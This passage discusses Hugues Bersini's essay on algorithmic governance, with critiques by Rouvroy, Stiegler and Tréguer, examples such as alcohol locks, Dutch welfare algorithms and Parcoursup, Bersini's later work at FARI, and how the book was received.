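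Rouvroy's central objection is that when nobody can disobey a rule, no violation brings it before a court, so nobody has to interpret or defend it. People can disobey an ordinary legal ban, and when they do, a court has to interpret the rule and decide whether it applies. She adds that a decision is just when the person who makes it can give reasons that fit the particular case and stand by them. Officials who follow a score are only obeying a calculation. They also have a strong motive to follow it, because a judge who releases a prisoner against the software's recommendation will be blamed if the prisoner reoffends.

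She also thinks such systems preserve existing injustice. Her example is a Boston app that used residents' phones to find potholes. Poorer districts had fewer smartphones, so they got fewer repairs. The Oakland simulation shows a similar problem in police records.

Stiegler disagreed with parts of her analysis, but his account of law bears directly on Bersini's forecast. He described the law as a promise people make to one another, knowing that reality will never fully live up to it. If it did, courts would be unnecessary. On this view, a rule that nobody can break has stopped being a law and become a fact about the world.

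### How Bersini could reply

In the slides, Bersini's answer is consent and common benefit, with open code that citizens help write. Such consent answers the charge of tyranny, but it doesn't help the man with the injured neighbour, who may well have voted for alcohol locks. It is also unclear how far Bersini would defend the strongest version of the forecast. Before the debate with Berns, he told G Square with a smile that he would "provoke him a little" by asking whether people could really entrust their fate to algorithms.

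Bersini could answer Rouvroy better by separating his cases. Much of her criticism concerns hidden rules that software derives from correlations. It fully applies to a list like Chicago's, where people could not know which habit or acquaintance had raised their score, but much less to an alcohol lock or a ticket gate, whose rule is obvious to anyone it stops. Parliament can debate such a rule before it takes effect. Belgians can also challenge a new law without breaking it, since anyone with a sufficient interest can ask the Constitutional Court to annul it within six months of its publication.

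But that court would examine the rule in general, not one driver's reasons on a particular night. To protect him, the lock needs an override. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the EU have had to include a system that warns speeding drivers or slows the car, and the driver can always overrule it or switch it off. An alcohol lock could work similarly, with a button that started the engine and recorded each use. The driver would then explain himself to a judge, who would excuse the trip to the hospital and penalise a trip home from the pub. Such a system would probably prevent a good deal of drink-driving. Drivers would also be able to disobey the rule again, and those who did would get a hearing and be punished if they had no good reason.

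## Who should write the software, and how the book was received

Whoever designs an alcohol lock decides whether it has an override button. People who write such software make decisions that used to belong to lawmakers and judges. Ghernaouti (2024), in *Gouvernance algorithmique et démocratie, des finalités divergentes*, objects that code is not law, and that the companies selling it would like people to accept it as law. In 2018, Bersini proposed giving code some of the legitimacy of law by letting citizens help write it. He subtitled his slides "Pour le peuple, par le peuple" ("for the people, by the people").

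### Three groups of developers

Bersini thought the large technology firms had concentrated data, technology and talent in their hands, and he wanted to take back control with remedies that roughly match these three. For data, he proposed open data sets that anyone may reuse. For technology, he wanted completely transparent algorithms developed as a commons, citing GitHub, a website where programmers publish and improve one another's code. For talent, he wanted to train rulers and citizens in digital technology and to "infiltrate" government with as many neutral, peer-recognised experts as possible.

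GitHub was an awkward choice as Bersini's model of a commons, because Microsoft had agreed three months earlier to buy it for $7.5 billion. But programmers can move open code to another site, so depending on GitHub is less of a problem than depending on data that only one company holds.

Bersini's last recommendation was that experts, citizens drawn by lot and elected politicians should develop public software together. He included the politicians "for ideological conflicts". Drawing citizens by lot, known as sortition, brings in people who would never stand for election. Bedock and Pilet (2020) analysed a 2017 French survey about whether citizens drawn by lot, elected politicians, or experts and business leaders should make the country's main decisions. Bersini wanted to combine roughly the same groups rather than choose between them.

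The publisher's description of the book doesn't include any of this plan. Bersini may have sketched it in the essay, but the earliest firm evidence for it is the slides, which date from more than a year and a half after the first edition.

### A limit on cars in the city centre

As an invented example of how the three groups might share the work, suppose a city wants fewer cars in its centre and plans to enforce the limit with bollards that sink only for authorised number plates. Nobody will be able to break the rule, so the people who write it have to get it right in advance.

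The experts first find that 41,000 drivers want to enter on a typical weekday, and calculate that the air would meet the legal standard if no more than 30,000 did. Existing law guarantees entry to 8,000 residents and disabled drivers. That leaves 22,000 places for the other 33,000 drivers, or two places for every three of them.

The citizens then test the draft rule on people they know, such as a nurse who visits patients at home and a plumber who can't take a boiler on the tram. They ask for an exemption for the 4,000 drivers in a similar position. This leaves 18,000 places for the remaining 29,000 drivers, whose chance of getting in falls from 67% to 62%.

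Somebody still has to decide how to share out those 18,000 places. An auction would favour the rich, while a lottery would treat everyone alike but give some places to people who could easily have taken the train. No calculation can settle this, so the decision falls to elected politicians, who have to defend it at the next election.

If they choose the lottery, the program can be very short. The bollard sinks for emergency vehicles, exempt number plates and the day's winners, and stays up for everyone else. A driver left outside can read the rule and see why they were not let in.

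The scheme's weak point is the division of work between experts and politicians. These experts measured the air only inside the centre. If they had included the surrounding districts, they might have found that many of the 11,000 excluded drivers now go through poorer streets to get around the centre. The choice of area would then hide a political conflict, much as the weights in a route planner can, and the politicians might never hear of it. Bersini's slides do not explain who decides that a conflict is ideological. His scheme would work better if citizens and politicians could each require the experts to redo the model.

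### How neutral are the experts?

Recognition by peers is a reasonable test of competence but a poor one of neutrality. Traffic engineers with the same training may agree because they all overlook the same thing. Computer scientists may also be too quick to see problems as computing problems, as Bersini concedes when he jokes about being "obtus".

Constantinidis (2025) argues that algorithms reproduce their designers' biases and that the officials who use them often don't understand them. One of her examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a program to select claims for checking, and the program treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

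Good intentions do not solve the problem either. Amsterdam later developed a program, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation, and took great care to make it fair. An early version wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch people, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live trial in 2023, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and the city abandoned it. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project. Its members were right to doubt that the experts could remove all bias, though they could not have predicted this one.

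### Can citizens judge code?

Few people chosen by lot could find an error in a program by reading it, so programmers should do this work. The code of The DAO was public, but its investors still missed the faulty withdrawal rule.

Citizens can, however, judge what a program does to people. La Vie des idées (2024) reviewed the best-known account of citizens doing so, David Robinson's *Voices in the Code*, which tells how Americans rewrote the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. In the 2000s, transplant specialists considered giving each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it, which would have moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients and others objected at public meetings and in written comments, and simulations showed who would gain and who would lose under each proposal.

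The system that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. It offers the best 20% of kidneys first to the patients likely to live longest with them, and age counts for much less in allocating the rest. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped patients, many of them black, whose doctors had been slow to put them on the list.

The case supports Bersini's belief that lay people can improve an algorithm, but the revision took about ten years. This is a problem for him because he argues for algorithmic governance on the grounds of urgency, and a government in a hurry will be tempted to leave citizens out. A limit on cars would take less time than a national transplant system, but dozens of such rules, each with its own panel, would still take years.

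It also matters who convenes the panel. According to *Le tirage au sort au XXIe siècle*, politicians and elites in search of legitimacy often set up these panels, mainly to make government effective again, while more radical democrats want sortition to transform the political system. A city that has already ordered its bollards could use a panel of 50 citizens to make the decision look democratic. One protection is to settle at the start what the citizens may change. IEAI (2025) similarly concluded from a participatory process on city AI in Amsterdam that clear and transparent objectives were essential if participants' expectations were to match the outcome.

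Brussels has tried something close to Bersini's mixture. Since 2021, its regional parliament has convened committees of 45 residents drawn by lot and 15 members of parliament, beginning with one on 5G. Experts brief the committee, and the residents and politicians deliberate together. The residents then take an advisory vote. The politicians have the final vote and must explain any rejection. These committees write recommendations instead of code, but their voting rule would give Bersini's scheme a way to break deadlocks, which his slides don't include.

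### Does transparency restrain power?

Bersini's fifth example of a benevolent Big Brother includes access to higher education. France introduced such a system in 2018, called Parcoursup, which helps to allocate university places. The government published the source code of the national program, but universities could use their own "local algorithms" to rank applicants. In June 2019, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that universities did not have to disclose these, overturning a Guadeloupe court's decision. In 2020, the Constitutional Council ruled that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round, which is too late for that year's applicants.

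Félix Tréguer, a French researcher on the history of computing and the state, includes the dispute over the local algorithms among many examples in his work. In *Face à l'automatisation des bureaucraties d'État, l'accommodement ou le refus* (2022), he argues that today's safeguards repeat a bargain from the 1970s that has already failed.

In 1968, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a future president of France, said that only "the machine" could reveal the consequences of major national decisions, because no human mind could grasp such problems in time. Bersini makes a similar claim half a century later. Many people at the time saw the computer as a tool of bureaucratic domination, and its spread led to strikes and protests. In Tréguer's account, reformers responded with concessions on privacy and transparency. A law of January 1978 protected privacy through a new regulator, the CNIL, and another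 law provided access to administrative documents. By the mid-1980s, much of the public had come to accept computers.

Forty years later, he finds that the surveillance people feared has arrived and that exceptions have left little of the right to information. Even so, governments and companies offer the same remedies for AI. More than 70 ethics charters appeared between 2016 and 2019. A 2016 French law gave citizens a right to see the algorithms behind administrative decisions about them, but officials often refuse requests, citing state or trade secrets.

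Tréguer shows that the safeguards did not prevent mass surveillance, but there might have been more of it without the 1978 laws. Courts have also stopped some systems. In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. A right to transparency can therefore be effective when a judge is willing to apply it.

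Bersini's scheme also differs from the 1970s bargain because citizens would help write the software before it came into use, whereas a right of access only lets them inspect it afterwards. Having experts inside government, as he proposes, would also address one of Tréguer's complaints, that relying on outside contractors weakens the skills of public servants.

They would not answer Tréguer's main objection. He argues that officials make bureaucracy bearable because they can interpret a rule, listen to people's circumstances or alert the public to an abuse. A fully automated service leaves people with nobody to persuade, which adds a practical side to Rouvroy's worry about rules that nobody can disobey. He also thinks governments often automate to save money, and notes that France tested software to find tax fraud on social media after cutting more than a quarter of some 12,000 tax inspection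 posts. If the aim is to do without staff, citizens who ask for a help desk beside the bollards will probably be refused, however open the code is. Tréguer therefore concludes that people should refuse the "digital state" instead of negotiating its terms.

The Belgian group PAC-G makes a related objection to open code, quoting the writers Laïnae and Alep, who see free software as only a way of developing and licensing programs that does not challenge the pursuit of efficiency. They also think citizens cannot take over digital technology, just as they cannot run a nuclear power station themselves. This argument is convincing for a global platform with its own data centres, but less so for the four-line rule on the bollards, which a city could run on its own computers and a resident could understand in a minute.

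### *Algocratie* and FARI

Bersini (2023) develops the subject in a second book, *Algocratie*, and asks in its subtitle whether "we" are going to give power to algorithms. The book has 149 pages and a preface by Gilles Babinet, a French digital entrepreneur who has advised his government on technology. The question resembles the one at the end of the 2017 description, but here Bersini specifies who would hand over the power.

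On 22 February 2023, Bersini gave a talk with nearly the same title at UM6P, a Moroccan university. According to a summary by Samia Erraji, he again described a society in crisis that must reorganise its politics to benefit from computing. He also still proposed that citizens write algorithms, and now called the project "Citicode". Erraji does not mention a role for elected politicians, so Bersini may have simplified the three-group scheme, or she may have shortened it.

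The clearest change is his distinction between algorithms that advise people and algorithms that constrain them, which the 2017 description does not separate. People can ignore a route planner's bad advice but not a locked gate, so constraints need a stronger mandate and a way to appeal. It therefore makes sense to spend the citizens' limited time on constraints first.

FARI, an institute Bersini helped to found, pursues the same programme. It belongs to the two Brussels universities, the French-speaking ULB and the Dutch-speaking VUB. FARI's profile of Bersini describes its subjects as "public goods" such as mobility, epidemics, access to jobs and schools, and the energy transition, much the same vocabulary as the essay's. The European Commission reports a budget of €9.91 million from the EU's recovery fund and four pilot projects completed in 2022, on administrative simplification, animal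 welfare, employment and an AI strategy for Brussels. On its page *Services for the civil society*, FARI promises to involve citizens from the start of a project, not only at the end.

One project on service robots followed this principle. According to FARI, residents first drew on their own experience to list what people in Brussels needed. Visitors to a science festival then voted on those needs and suggested uses for robots. Participants devised robots for the problems with the most votes and developed the ideas through quick prototypes. Citizens had real influence on the design, but the stakes were low because the robots were only concepts and took away no one's freedom.

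A citizens' jury on electricity came closer to the hard cases in the essay. FARI asked jurors to consider a future shortage in which an AI system would decide how much power each Brussels household received. Ana Pop Stefanija, the researcher who ran the jury, warned that a system built only for efficiency can be completely unfair, and cited the Dutch benefits scandal. The jury's task was to examine the principle of such a system, and lay people can contribute more at that early stage than by checking finished code.

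In autumn 2026, FARI also began advising the fourth Brussels citizens' assembly on climate, whose subject is digital technology. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reports that about 65 residents drawn by lot will hear from experts and send recommendations to the regional government in February 2027. All of Bersini's groups take part, but the politicians make the decisions and nobody writes software. Hannaert adds that 40% of Brussels residents aged 16 to 74 are digitally vulnerable. A fair draw would bring many of them into a project like Citicode, so they would first need the training that Bersini recommended in 2018.

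### Superintelligence and existential risk

In his 2018 slides, Bersini listed "superintelligent" computing first among the opportunities. In AI safety debates, the word usually means a system that surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Some researchers fear such a system could escape human control and cause human extinction. Bersini neither defined the word nor mentioned this danger, and the software in his slides was fairly ordinary.

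Bersini's examples in February 2023 were of the same kind: satellite navigation, Netflix recommendations, bank ratings and the management of Covid vaccinations. The concerns Erraji reports are about how algorithms change people's behaviour, decisions and life together. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of the most powerful AI. Marco Dorigo, who runs IRIDIA with Bersini, signed it. In Ruidant (2023), *Fascinante, l’IA va bouleverser la recherche et la société*, Dorigo said he wanted to alert politicians and the public, and thought that trying to block AI was unrealistic. Bersini may not share these views.

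Bersini later spoke at a seminar in Brussels, probably in early 2024, on "the great replacement: when neural AI devours everything in its path", according to the programme in Fondation d'Arenberg's *L’Intelligence Artificielle amie ou ennemie*. "The great replacement", a provocative phrase he borrowed from a far-right conspiracy theory about immigration, could refer to neural networks displacing older AI methods or to machines displacing workers. Either reading suggests that he took the recent progress in AI seriously, but the title is weak evidence of his opinion on AI hype.

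No clear statement by Bersini on extinction risk was known at the end of 2026. The description of his 2017 essay doesn't mention the subject, but that is little evidence of his view, because a short book on public services could leave it out whether he feared extinction or dismissed the idea.

### Reception

The essay seems to have had a modest public reception. Reviews and scholarly citations are hard to find. The engineering school's magazine promoted it with a box and an interview, but Bersini taught there, so the attention was hardly independent. TIC à l'école's *Liste de livres à lire (pour l'année scolaire et après...)* (2021) recommends more than 70 books to Belgian teachers, including several on algorithms and AI, but not Bersini's. Even FARI's profile of him, which names 13 of his books, omits both this essay and *Algocratie*. The Academy published a second edition, so it thought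 the book worth keeping in print, but sales may still have been quite small.

His ideas had more success among Belgian institutions. His slides bear the mark of the Belgian Senate and the date September 2018, and the Senate's 2019 report used much the same list of examples, which may have come from the slides rather than the book. The Royal Academy also kept him involved in its public work. It and its Flemish counterpart published *Serving Society* (Acheroy, Bartholomée and colleagues, 2023), a free volume on subjects including AI, energy, mobility and democracy. Its contributors include Bersini and Xavier Dieux, who had warned in 2017 that those who understood the algorithms would confiscate power.
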